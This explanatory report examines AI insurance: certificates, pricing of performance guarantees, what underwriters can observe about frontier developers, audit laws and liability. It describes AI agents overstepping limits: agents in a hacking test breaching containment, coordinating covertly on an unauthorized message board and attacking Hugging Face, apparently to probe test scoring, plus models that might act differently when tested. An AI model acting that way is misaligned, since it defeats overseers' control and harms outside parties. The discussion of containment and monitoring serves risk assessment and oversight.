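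The model concerns human experts, so it may not fully apply to AI agents, but it helps explain why a company like AIUC might combine a certificate with insurance. Businesses choosing a voice agent value the audit, so AIUC can charge ElevenLabs for a certificate to show them. An insurer that audits only for its own use can't easily collect that money. Combining the certificate with insurance creates AIUC's conflict of interest, but it may also pay for more testing.

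### Electrical goods and crash tests

Insurers have previously funded safety testing by organizations that don't sell insurance. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people.

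| | UL | IIHS | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Insurers at first, later mainly manufacturers | Car insurers | The company seeking the certificate |
| Who tests | UL's engineers | IIHS's engineers | AIUC, with outside auditors checking controls |
| Does the tester sell insurance? | No | No | Yes |
| What the public sees | A label on approved products | Ratings for each model | A certificate or badge |

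UL is the closer precedent for a certificate. Fire insurers lost money when badly made wires and lamps burned buildings down, so they wanted strict tests and shared the cost of running them. Manufacturers later paid for tests of their own products, which gave UL some of the same conflict of interest that AIUC has, although UL didn't earn a commission on fire policies.

Electrical products became much safer over the following decades. How much UL contributed is unclear, because wiring codes and building rules also improved. AI agents are harder to certify than lamps in one respect, because a software company can replace the model behind its agent overnight. A lamp that leaves the factory next month should be the same as the one UL tested, and UL's inspectors can visit the factory to check.

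The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) avoids the problem of companies paying for their own grades. It generally buys the cars it tests from dealers, so a carmaker can't send it a specially strengthened one or choose a more lenient tester. Many insurers share the cost, so none has to fund research alone that its rivals would also benefit from. Trout and colleagues want insurers to support a similar body for AI that would study risks affecting many companies at once and develop shared safety methods.

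Crash tests have changed how companies build cars, though sometimes only in the parts of the car that IIHS tested. In 2012 it began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their cars to pass. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn that rating again.

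An AI company could do something similar by training its agent to resist the exact attacks in AIUC's last round of tests. AIUC can make this harder by changing the attacks, and Limebear says it may update the standard every quarter. The insurers behind the policies could also hire another firm to attack a few certified agents each year, using tests that neither AIUC nor the companies have seen.

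## How are AI performance guarantees priced, and what do error rates leave out?

Under its aiSure policies, Munich Re pays when a vendor's AI is less accurate than the vendor promised its customers. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the model's quality and stability determine the premium, so a vendor with a better product pays less. This pricing comes closer to rewarding safer AI than most AI insurance does, but it mainly rewards a low rate of ordinary errors.

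### From a promise to a payment

A performance guarantee starts with a metric that the vendor and the insurer can both check. Dennis Bertram runs AI underwriting at Mosaic, an insurer that sells this cover with Munich Re. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, he gives as examples a valuation tool that comes within 10% of a property's sale price, a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that catches 98% of fraudulent transactions. The insurer writes the threshold into the policy and compares the model's predictions with what happens.

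Before agreeing to a threshold, the insurer needs the same comparison for the model's past predictions to judge whether the promise is realistic. Munich Re also looks at how the vendor trained the model and how it monitors and updates it. In *Insuring AI*, Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel (2023) writes that the company also reviews stress tests and how much performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Subsets matter because a detector that catches 99% of card fraud but only 60% of bank transfer fraud would have a lower average if criminals switched to transfers.

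In Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, the insurer of a product such as a chatbot pays if the model does worse than promised and this causes a loss. The insurance might therefore not cover a single very costly error. If a vendor promises an error rate below 2% and the model stays at 1.5%, the vendor has kept its promise even if one of those errors cost a customer $5 million. A vendor could promise no errors, but it would presumably pay much more for the insurance.

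Policies can also exclude losses with causes outside the model. Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?* describes cover for US mortgage lenders that use AI to screen borrowers. The cover pays when the model's mistakes lead to more defaults than it predicted, but not when the extra defaults result from interest rates, a recession or new regulation. If a lender expected 2% of its borrowers to default and 5% did, in a year when unemployment rose sharply, the lender and the insurer would have to work out how many of the extra defaults were due to the model's mistakes.

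Many of the known customers sell narrow predictions. Carrier Management describes a guarantee for TWAICE, whose AI estimates the health of electric car batteries. Another customer, MKIII, predicts which credit union borrowers will default, and aiSure covers its losses from inaccurate predictions, according to Munich Re's *Case Study*. A battery test or a missed loan payment eventually shows whether the model was right.

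Chatbots are harder to guarantee because someone has to decide which answers count as errors. Armilla has tried, working with Lloyd's of London on a warranty for AI that underperforms, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Munich Re says that a guarantee for generative AI should cover one specified task, limit what users can ask about, and clearly define false information. For example, a travel company could guarantee that its chatbot quotes the right baggage fee but would struggle to guarantee good advice.

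### Pricing a promise to stay below 2%

Suppose a vendor's model sorts invoices into tax categories. The insurer tests it on 10,000 independent invoices and it gets 150 wrong, an error rate of 1.5%. A different 10,000 invoices would give a slightly different rate, and the standard error measures how different:

√(0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.12 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from about 1.3% to 1.7%.

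The vendor wants to promise a customer that the model will make errors on no more than 2% of next year's 10,000 invoices, and that it will pay $1,000 for each error beyond the first 200. If next year's invoices resemble the test invoices, the chance of more than 200 errors is about 1 in 300, even allowing for uncertainty in the test result. The insurer should expect to pay less than $50 a year.

No insurer would sell the policy for $50, because next year's invoices may be different. Suppose the insurer estimates a 10% chance that a change in January raises the error rate to 4%. The model would then make 400 errors, and the insurer would pay for 200 of them, or $200,000. That possibility adds $20,000 to the expected loss, and with a 30% loading the premium is about $26,000. Almost all of the premium covers the chance of a change, which the 10,000 tests can't measure.

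Prosiegel distinguishes two ways the data can change. In covariate shift, the model gets different inputs, for example because the customer opens an office in Germany and starts sending German invoices. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if a new tax law moves software subscriptions into another category, a model that learned the old rules perfectly could get every subscription wrong.

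The insurer can reward a vendor for catching these changes early. If the vendor checks a sample of invoices every month and restores the old error rate within three months, the model makes about 212 errors instead of 400, and the premium could fall from $26,000 to less than $2,000. The saving gives the vendor a reason to do the checks, and the vendor can easily prove that it does them.

Munich Re also says it can price this risk automatically in real time, and it points to research on estimating errors before anyone knows the right answers. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) starts from the confidence score a model attaches to each answer. A model that is 97% confident about every invoice should get 3% of them wrong. But models are often overconfident, so the researchers correct the scores using cases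 with known answers. Their main method assumes that new cases come from the same source as the known ones. If they don't, the error estimates could be wrong, and that is when the insurer needs them most.

A vendor that rents its model from another company has less control, since the developer can change the model at any time. Munich Re cites research that found GPT-4's performance got significantly worse over time. Munich Re suggests that insurers respond by adjusting the threshold, charging more, or pausing the guarantee when they expect or detect a significant decline. Pausing the guarantee protects the insurer but leaves the customer without cover just as the model gets worse.

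### Ruling out rare failures

An insurer can estimate a model's error rate from 150 errors in 10,000 tests, but it may see no examples of a rare and very expensive failure. If the true rate of such a failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so statisticians use 3 ÷ n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure.

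| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 3,300 | About 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

Even three million tests without a failure may not be enough for an insurer to set a price. The true failure rate might be zero, but the tests can't rule out a rate of one in a million. If each failure would cost $100 million, that rate means an expected loss of $100 per use, or $1 billion a year at 10 million uses a year.

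The tests also have to be independent. A tester could write 1,000 situations and have a language model reword each one 3,000 times, producing three million tests. But if the model being tested handles every version of a situation the same way, those three million tests provide no more evidence than 1,000 would.

The bound applies only to the kind of use the tests sample. Three million customer service conversations can't show what an agent would do with control of a power station. They are also weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards, random tests would probably miss it for a long time. But once an attacker finds it and posts it online, it may work for everyone who copies it. Munich Re suggests simulating many attacks on a model's private data and using the success rate to estimate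 how often the data will leak. This is much better than testing only ordinary requests, but real attackers may be more inventive than simulated ones.

A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and cut pollution during them. Repeating those tests would only have added misleading evidence that the cars were clean. If an AI model did something similar, three million clean results would give an underwriter false confidence.

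### One fault, a hundred claims

Suppose the insurer sells the $26,000 invoice policy to 100 vendors, each with a 10% chance of the change that costs $200,000. It collects $2.6 million in premiums and expects to pay $2 million in claims. If the changes have separate causes, about ten vendors will claim in a typical year, and more than 20 will rarely do so. But if all 100 vendors rent the same model and the change is an update to that model, the insurer has a 90% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 10% chance of paying $20 million. The vendors' test results could be identical in both cases.

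Leung and colleagues give examples of what could cause this, such as an update that makes a model hallucinate on one kind of prompt, or a regulator's order to take the model off the market. Insuring vendors that use different models should help, but perhaps less than insurers hope. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) investigated whether different models make mistakes on the same cases. All three work for Munich Re or its subsidiary HSB.

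Researchers trained eight language models, most of them from different developers, to judge whether sentences from financial news were positive, negative or neutral. The models' errors were more widely correlated than those of the image models they also tested. The researchers attribute this to the language models' similar design, though some of the overlap may come from ambiguous sentences that are hard for any model to classify. The language models were small by today's standards, and the researchers didn't try to make them as accurate as possible. Still, the result suggests a company that switches to a second supplier may get many of the same mistakes.

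### Evaluations that weren't designed for insurers

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that the usual evaluations of AI models are poorly suited to underwriting. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and they are "not designed to predict real-world loss", as quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). A model that scores well can still misread an instruction or make up a refund policy.

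Many leading models also score close to the maximum on benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, so an underwriter learns little from comparing it with a rival that scores 97%. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Gallagher Re also points out that current methods don't measure whether several customers' systems would fail together.

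Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Gallagher Re also warns that if more developers restrict access this way and keep independent evaluators out, insurers will have to guess at the risk and will probably charge more or cover less.

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about using test scores, which they call "quasi-actuarial data", in place of missing claims. They compare this to penetration testing, in which a company pays hackers to look for weaknesses before criminals find them. A test of the agent a customer uses today could be more informative than a claim against the version the customer used two years ago.

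The two positions are compatible, because Gallagher Re is mostly criticising general benchmarks, while Trout and colleagues want insurers to test the customer's own system. Gallagher Re sees promise in newer evaluations, such as one by the testing company Artificial Analysis that also scores hallucinations and whether a model can identify gaps in its knowledge. Running another of that company's evaluations on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. An insurer could easily afford that for a policy worth millions, but it would take about a fifth of the $26,000 premium in the invoice example.

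Even a good test gives the insurer only a failure rate, which it still has to convert into dollars. Two agents could each fail 2% of their tests, one by giving customers the wrong opening hours and the other by deleting customer records.

### Pricing an agent by what it does

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to make that conversion using records of an agent's actions, such as each file it opened and each command it ran. They score every action on five features, including how much it could affect and how hard it would be to undo. An action that changes nothing, like reading a file, scores zero. They then combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim. Deleting a database of bank accounts would therefore produce a much larger estimate than deleting one of test data.

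The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, which they matched to hypothetical customers. They compared it with charging all users of an AI product the same price.

| Measure | Same price for everyone | Using action records |
|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error, simulated tasks | $17,700 | $569 |
| Average pricing error, real records matched to financial customers | $6,080 | $1,890 |
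| Average pricing error, real records matched to read-only customers | $2,558 | $10 |

For the two rows of real records, the researchers set prices without using any data from that type of customer. In the simulation, charging every customer the same price meant that low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, which raised the price for everyone else. Pricing by action records avoids this.

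The $569 figure is based on "true" losses that the researchers calculated with their own rules, not on claims an insurer had paid. Their prices use the same information as those rules, so the prices and losses should agree closely, which makes the figure less impressive. In an audit, experts accepted 295 of 300 calculated losses unchanged, but the researchers say this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. A more demanding test used 5,000 real coding records. Given one risky run and one safe run, the score ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that was harder to explain was correct about 68% of the time.

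In the study, accurate prices did nothing to reduce the worst losses. Losses fell only when the system used the score to stop or review risky actions before the agent completed them. On the real coding records, the system intervened in 18.8% of tasks and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but intervened in 51.3% of tasks. The records were fixed in advance, so customers couldn't respond to a higher price by restricting their agents. The study therefore can't show whether discounts would make customers more careful.

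Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, such as one that reviews contracts. This excludes the agents that worry AI safety researchers most, those that explore freely, improve themselves or set new goals. Xu and colleagues say the method can't price these agents because an insurer would have no comparable records.

### Cheap cover from a dangerous developer

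Munich Re's *aiSure* page describes AI insurance as suited to "high frequency, low severity events" and contrasts it with policies against catastrophic loss. Michael von Gablenz, who runs the company's AI insurance team, has called premiums a "soft regulation" signal of model quality, according to Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. That description is reasonable if quality means how often a model makes the errors named in the contract.

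Suppose two frontier developers each sell the invoice model with its 1.5% error rate. One spends $50 million a year protecting its most capable models from theft and testing whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. The other spends almost nothing on either. Both would pay about $26,000 to insure their invoice guarantee, because neither kind of spending changes how many invoices the model gets wrong. An insurer would need a separate policy, with its own underwriting questions, to charge the second developer more. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) likewise treats performance warranties as one of several layers of cover, alongside cyber, product liability and AI liability insurance.

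Premiums could be low even as the risk of catastrophe grows. Trout and colleagues report that AI agents have become more accurate while the worst incidents have become more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. They also expect future models to gain more dangerous abilities, for example in biology. Performance insurance would get cheaper for a model that sorted invoices better than its predecessor, even if it were also more useful to a terrorist.

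## What can an underwriter observe about a frontier AI developer?

An insurer can charge a careless frontier developer more than a careful one only if it can tell them apart. It can test a voice agent that books appointments by using it for an afternoon. But a frontier developer does much of its riskiest work on models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Most of what an underwriter learns about that work comes from the developer, which wants a lower premium.

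The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Who has it now | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on an application form | Which controls the developer claims to have | Any insurer that asks | At the next change to its systems |
| Safety policies and system cards | What the developer has promised, and the tests it chose to report | Anyone | At the next model, or the next rewrite of the policy |
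| Outside tests of a released model | How the product behaves with its safeguards on | Customers, or chosen partners if the developer restricts the model | At the next update |
| Internal models and records | Unreleased models, logs and near misses | Staff, and any evaluators the developer invites | Within weeks, unless the access continues |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Whether staff do what the policies require | Hardly anyone yet | Stays current while they are there |
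| Incidents that harmed outsiders | That a safeguard failed | Victims, then the public | Slowly, if the cause is still there |

### From the form to the building

Trout and colleagues suggest questions for companies that run AI agents, and most of them also suit a developer. An underwriter would ask whether a system recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it gets, and whether it works with other agents. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful answers concern people, such as who is in charge of AI risk, what authority that person has, and whether they can explain the company's main safeguards. An article on Mondaq also suggests asking whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system.

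Staff can bluff more easily on a form than in a conversation. If an underwriter asks the head of safety when she last delayed a release, a vague answer is informative. But careful and careless developers can both truthfully answer yes when a form asks whether they isolate agents during testing or red-team their models.

A developer's published documents are somewhat better evidence than its answers on a private form. A system card, released with a new model, describes how the developer tested the model and what it found. A 2025 California law, SB 53, also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The same law requires them to report certain serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A false statement in a public framework is riskier for the developer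 than one on a private form, because every employee can read it and some will know that it's false. But the developer writes its own framework and can promise very little.

An underwriter also has to avoid penalizing developers for disclosing failures. Suppose one developer's system card lists twelve serious failures and a rival's lists two. The model with twelve may be worse, or its developer may have looked harder and hidden less. An insurer that based premiums on the number of reported failures would encourage both developers to report fewer.

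Outside testers can examine a model without relying on the developer's account of it. Trout and colleagues recommend that they keep attacking the model over a long conversation, because refusals often weaken by the tenth request. They also recommend chaos testing, which Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered for ordinary software. Testers deliberately cause a fault, for example by making one agent in a group produce false data, and watch whether the other agents catch the error or spread it. Passing many tests can't rule out a rare disaster, but a failed test is hard for the developer to dismiss.

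Developers restrict access to some of the most dangerous models but not others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and found it strong at offensive hacking, according to Risk & Insurance. The institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, did about as well. An underwriter who knew only about Anthropic's restrictions might have charged Anthropic for this danger without charging OpenAI for a similar one.

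Trout and colleagues propose that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. No private tester could produce those scores. An insurer would have to take them on trust because it couldn't see the questions.

However, testing a released product shows only how the customer version behaves. Developers sometimes weaken a model's safeguards for internal tests, and an insurer needs access inside the company to learn about those tests.

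An underwriter with access inside the company could see unreleased models, pre-release test records, and reports of near misses. Another useful measure is the override rate, which is how often human reviewers reject what an agent proposes. If reviewers approved all of the last 40,000 requests, they may have stopped reading them. Trout and colleagues think underwriters should reward deeper access with "meaningfully lower premiums". They report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on what engineers find in safety reports.

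A developer has good reasons to refuse an outside evaluator access to a frontier model. Every extra person with access increases the risk that the model leaks, and a stolen model could cause the kind of loss the insurer is worried about. The evaluator might also learn trade secrets. The two sides could agree that the evaluator works on the developer's own machines and takes away only a summary of the findings, but the insurer would then know less about how the evaluator reached them.

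Insurers have a cheaper way to monitor businesses that rent a model. Trout and colleagues want the model's developer to tell insurers which version a business uses, whether its content filters are on, and how often its agents take high-impact actions such as moving money. This works because the developer is a third party. A developer buying its own insurance would be reporting on itself. A cloud company could supply some of the data instead, but Google is both a cloud company and a frontier developer.

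An evaluator who works inside the company every day can see things that a visitor would miss, such as staff routinely skipping a safety review in the last week before a launch. The evidence also stays current. The value of this evidence depends on whom the evaluator reports to and who can remove them. An evaluator who shares an office with the engineers for two years may also start to adopt their views.

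A developer can easily hide near misses, but an incident with a victim is hard to hide because the victim can report it. A developer with no known incidents may have excellent safeguards, poor monitoring or good luck, and with only a few frontier developers to compare, an underwriter can't do much to tell which.

### Containment is easier to check than training

Insurers can inspect some of a developer's precautions, as they already do with locks and sprinklers. An expert can check who is able to copy a model, whether a test environment can reach the internet, and how quickly staff can shut down an agent. If the developer claims it can stop every running agent within ten minutes, the insurer can ask for a drill.

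Some controls are easier to trust than others. Trout and colleagues give the example of CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that separates the instructions an agent follows from the data it reads. Its security guarantees come from its design, so an expert can study that design once, but would have to keep testing a filter that looks for malicious text.

It is much harder to check whether training made a model safe. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can read them as an engineer reads a wiring diagram. Researchers are developing tools to analyze what happens inside a model, but Trout and colleagues report that experts don't agree on how reliable these tools are. The tools also require extensive access to the model. An underwriter can confirm which data the developer used, which tests it ran and who approved the release. This is evidence of diligence, but a diligent developer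 could still train an unsafe model.

Fortunately, an insurer can sometimes price a precaution without settling this question. Suppose a model's escape from testing would cost the insurer $500 million. The expected loss is:

chance that the model tries to escape × chance that containment fails × $500 million

The insurer might not know whether the chance of an escape attempt is 1% a year or 20%. If an escape would cause $500 million in losses and containment fails one time in ten, the expected annual loss is between $500,000 and $10 million. If the developer improves containment so that it fails one time in fifty, the range falls to between $100,000 and $2 million. The insurer still doesn't know how large the risk is, but it knows the improvement removed 80% of it, so it could reasonably take 80% off whatever it charges for expected losses from escapes.

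The weakness in this calculation is the one-in-fifty escape rate, because a test environment that stopped last year's model 98% of the time may stop a more capable one only half the time. The developer would have to repeat the containment test with each new model, ideally using testers who know about the latest escapes.

### What could an underwriter have known about Hugging Face?

In July 2026, without being told to, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mondaq, this was not a malfunction in the usual sense, because breaking out was an efficient way to reach the goal OpenAI had set.

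If an underwriter had reviewed OpenAI in June, OpenAI would probably have stated on the application form that it isolated agents during hacking tests, since it believed that it did. Testing the models on sale wouldn't have revealed much about the environment used for those tests. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) identifies the failures as weakened safeguards and breached containment, and a customer testing a released product would have seen neither.

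The underwriter's best chance of finding the way out of the test environment would have been to send an expert to attack it, though the expert might still have missed it. But an underwriter who knew only that a developer was testing a model's hacking skills with weakened safeguards could have asked for proof of containment before offering cover.

Incident history would not have helped an underwriter before the attack, and it would have taken days to reflect OpenAI's probable role. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If an insurer had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its agents had recently attacked anyone, an employee could honestly have said no.

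OpenAI, the model-testing nonprofit METR and the safety research group Redwood Research all published reports on August 26. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Mondaq's article describes the breach as the work of a single agent, so an underwriter relying on it would have asked how OpenAI keeps an agent off the internet. METR's findings suggest also asking how OpenAI keeps agents from communicating with each other, which chaos testing could examine.

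METR also concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. This affects which repair an insurer should reward, because only hiding the answers better would still leave agents with a reason to break out.

These findings are far more useful to an underwriter than anything on a form, but they arrived six weeks after the attack. Trout and colleagues think an investigation should also examine the company's decisions, as aviation investigators do after a crash. An insurer renewing OpenAI's policy would want to know whether anyone had ignored a warning from earlier tests and whether the monitoring thresholds were sensible. If someone did ignore a warning, a better test environment wouldn't fix the problem.

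### Audit laws and pledges

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, although CBS News' headline describes them as doing so.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Who sees the results |
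|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Large frontier developers | Anyone can read the safety framework |
| SB 813 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Auditors that want the state's designation | The law gives insurers no right to see an audit |
| AB 1405 | Signed; bans unregistered auditors from January 1, 2029 | Anyone who sells or carries out a covered audit | The audited company gets the report |
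| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 | The largest frontier developers | Federal overseers |

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows how California tries to keep auditors independent. The state's criteria for designating auditors must consider whether an auditor is free of the audited company's control. The auditor may accept a market-rate fee from that company, but the fee can't depend on the result. A designated auditor must also report every year on its methods and changes in its funding. The law doesn't require it to report what it found at each company, so an insurer could use these reports to compare auditors but not developers.

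AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or assigning anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for the audit's subject at the audited company, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Each audit report has to describe what the auditor examined, what it found, how the company should fix any problems, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. That last item would be valuable to an underwriter because it compares the company's published promises with what an auditor observed. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives the report to the audited company, but the summary doesn't mention insurers.

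The insurer can refuse to quote a price until the developer hands over the report, so it doesn't need a law to see it. California makes it more likely that a credible report exists, and lets the insurer rely on the state's vetting of the auditor.

There are two gaps. First, both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 would probably qualify, but an insurer's own inspection might not if it covered dangers that no California law addresses. Second, two designated auditors could measure safety differently. Amendments on August 24 removed a proposed state commission and instructions to develop minimum safety standards, according to a letter from BSA, a software industry group that welcomed the change. An underwriter will have to read both developers' audits to notice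 that one was easier to pass.

None of this will help with policies that start this winter. SB 813 gave the state until January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating auditors. Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 that moves that deadline up to May 1, 2027, and also brings the register forward to 2027. The order calls for advice by November 16, 2026, on whether designated auditors should work inside frontier developers and whether developers should have to report losing control of a model.

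The news agency ANI reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. For an insurer, the important details are whether the evaluators can see unreleased models, whether they may speak to underwriters, and whether the developer can end the arrangement after a bad finding.

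The voluntary accord that Sacks thought insurance could strengthen could also provide evidence. Trump and six technology companies signed it on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord isn't legally enforceable, but an insurer could make the same commitments binding on its own customers by writing them into a policy. A developer that dropped its outside auditor would then risk losing its cover.

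The FRONTIER Act would go furthest, because it would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, who would report to federal overseers. Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay these auditors. He would rather require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers hire the experts, since insurers lose money when an assessment is wrong. He thinks Congress could do this by amending the bill. But he accepts that the insurance requirement wouldn't work for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer that couldn't cover the losses has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

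### Why a developer might not look

Better audits won't help an insurer much if developers avoid finding out about problems. Suppose a $300,000 test has a one in three chance of revealing a serious weakness. If it does, and the developer tells its insurer, the premium rises by $6 million. A developer that would disclose the result therefore faces an expected cost of $2.3 million and may prefer not to run the test.

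The insurer can reduce the expected cost of a test by giving the developer time to fix any problems it finds. Trout and colleagues propose auditing in two rounds with a gap for repairs, and raising the premium only if the problem remains in the second round. If a repair costs $600,000, the expected cost of the test falls to $500,000. The insurer could then offer a $500,000 discount to every developer that runs the test.

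An insurer could also charge untested developers more. Weil thinks insurers should add a surcharge, in effect a "tax on opacity", when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. In the example, an insurer that assumed the worst would charge every untested developer the extra $6 million, so a developer could save money by taking the test.

A developer could still hire three testers and send the insurer only the best report. To prevent this, the insurer could agree on the tester in advance and receive the results directly. It could also require the developer to disclose every test it had commissioned. Even then, the insurer would not know about anything strange that an engineer noticed but chose not to write down.

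Lawsuits give developers another reason to keep quiet. As with cyberattacks, a record that helps the insurer can also help the people suing.

SB 813 could make developers more or less willing to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favor, which would encourage developers to get one. But the wording doesn't limit the audit's relevance to the defense, so a plaintiff could point to a weakness that the auditor found and the developer ignored. According to Weil, an earlier version of the bill would have shielded developers from liability if they met an approved private standard. He thinks a shield encourages companies to do only what is required to qualify for it.

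Trout and colleagues want governments to change the rules on which documents companies must hand over in a lawsuit, so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy records. They also want a database of anonymized reports like the one NASA runs for aviation. A developer could report a near miss there without giving its insurer or a plaintiff a document that names it. Insurers would learn which safeguards tend to fail across the industry, but they couldn't use the reports to decide which customers to charge more.

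Secrecy has a drawback too, since an injured person may need those records to prove a case. A reasonable compromise would be to protect a company's own analysis of an incident but keep the underlying logs available to courts.

Weil would also require insurers to disclose their assessments of developers and would hold insurers liable for false ones. Disclosure would let outsiders check whether an insurer had been too lenient, but it would also make developers more reluctant to show the insurer anything embarrassing. Regulators might therefore have to see the full assessment while the public saw only a summary.

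### A yearly policy and a new model every few months

Insurers usually sell liability cover for a year at a time. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during one policy. An underwriter might examine a developer in January, when its agents can work alone for a day, and by December be insuring agents that can work alone for a week.

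Weil proposes insuring the developer's operations as a whole, rather than a particular model, and adjusting the price as those operations change. Workers' compensation insurers already do something similar. They base a premium on the employer's estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year, when they know the actual payroll. An AI insurer could base the premium on how widely it expects a developer to deploy its models, then correct it in the same way.

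A year-end correction works for growth but not for a new kind of danger, because it comes too late to prevent an accident during the year. For larger changes, Weil proposes that the insurer reassess the developer mid-year. His examples are a new frontier training run, a decision to let anyone download a model that the developer previously kept on its own servers, and abilities beyond those the insurer originally evaluated. The existing policy would still cover ordinary updates.

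The policy would have to define these triggers precisely. A developer may not know that a model has a new ability until someone tests for it, and developers can disagree about when a large update becomes a new model. A training run is easier to define because the insurer could set a threshold for computing power. A developer might stay just below the threshold, but it would still have to record how much computing power it used.

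The timing of the review matters as much as the definition. A developer under pressure to launch will want the insurer's answer in days, while a serious examination could take weeks. The policy could keep covering the old models and exclude the new one until the review is finished. But the insurer needs to start the review before launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a policy that triggered a review only when a model went on sale could have missed the danger.

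## Which harms would an AI developer have to pay for?

Even an underwriter with complete information about a frontier developer would charge only for harm the developer might have to pay for. Suppose an escaped AI agent hacks into a port and wrecks cranes worth $20 million. The port closes for a week, and trucking firms and shops that depend on it lose $180 million. US courts generally reject negligence claims from companies that lost money only because an accident damaged someone else's property. The developer might therefore owe $20 million to the port but nothing to the trucking firms and shops.

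If a precaution cuts the yearly chance of this accident from 2% to 1%, it prevents $2 million of expected harm. But it reduces the developer's expected liability by only $200,000, so with a 30% loading the premium falls by $260,000.

In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California policy group about this gap. They argue that requiring developers to buy insurance wouldn't close it, because premiums track risk only if companies have to pay for the harm they cause.

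### When careful developers still pay

People who sue an AI developer mostly rely on five kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the person suing generally has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | A developer skips a containment test and its agent attacks a hospital |
| Product liability | The product had a defect or lacked a warning, and this caused the harm | A chatbot's design makes a vulnerable user's delusions worse |
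| Defamation | The developer published a false statement that damaged a reputation | A search summary invents a lawsuit |
| Copyright | The developer copied a work without permission or a legal exception | A developer downloads pirated books |
| Contract | The developer broke a promise to its customer | A model is less accurate than its maker guaranteed |

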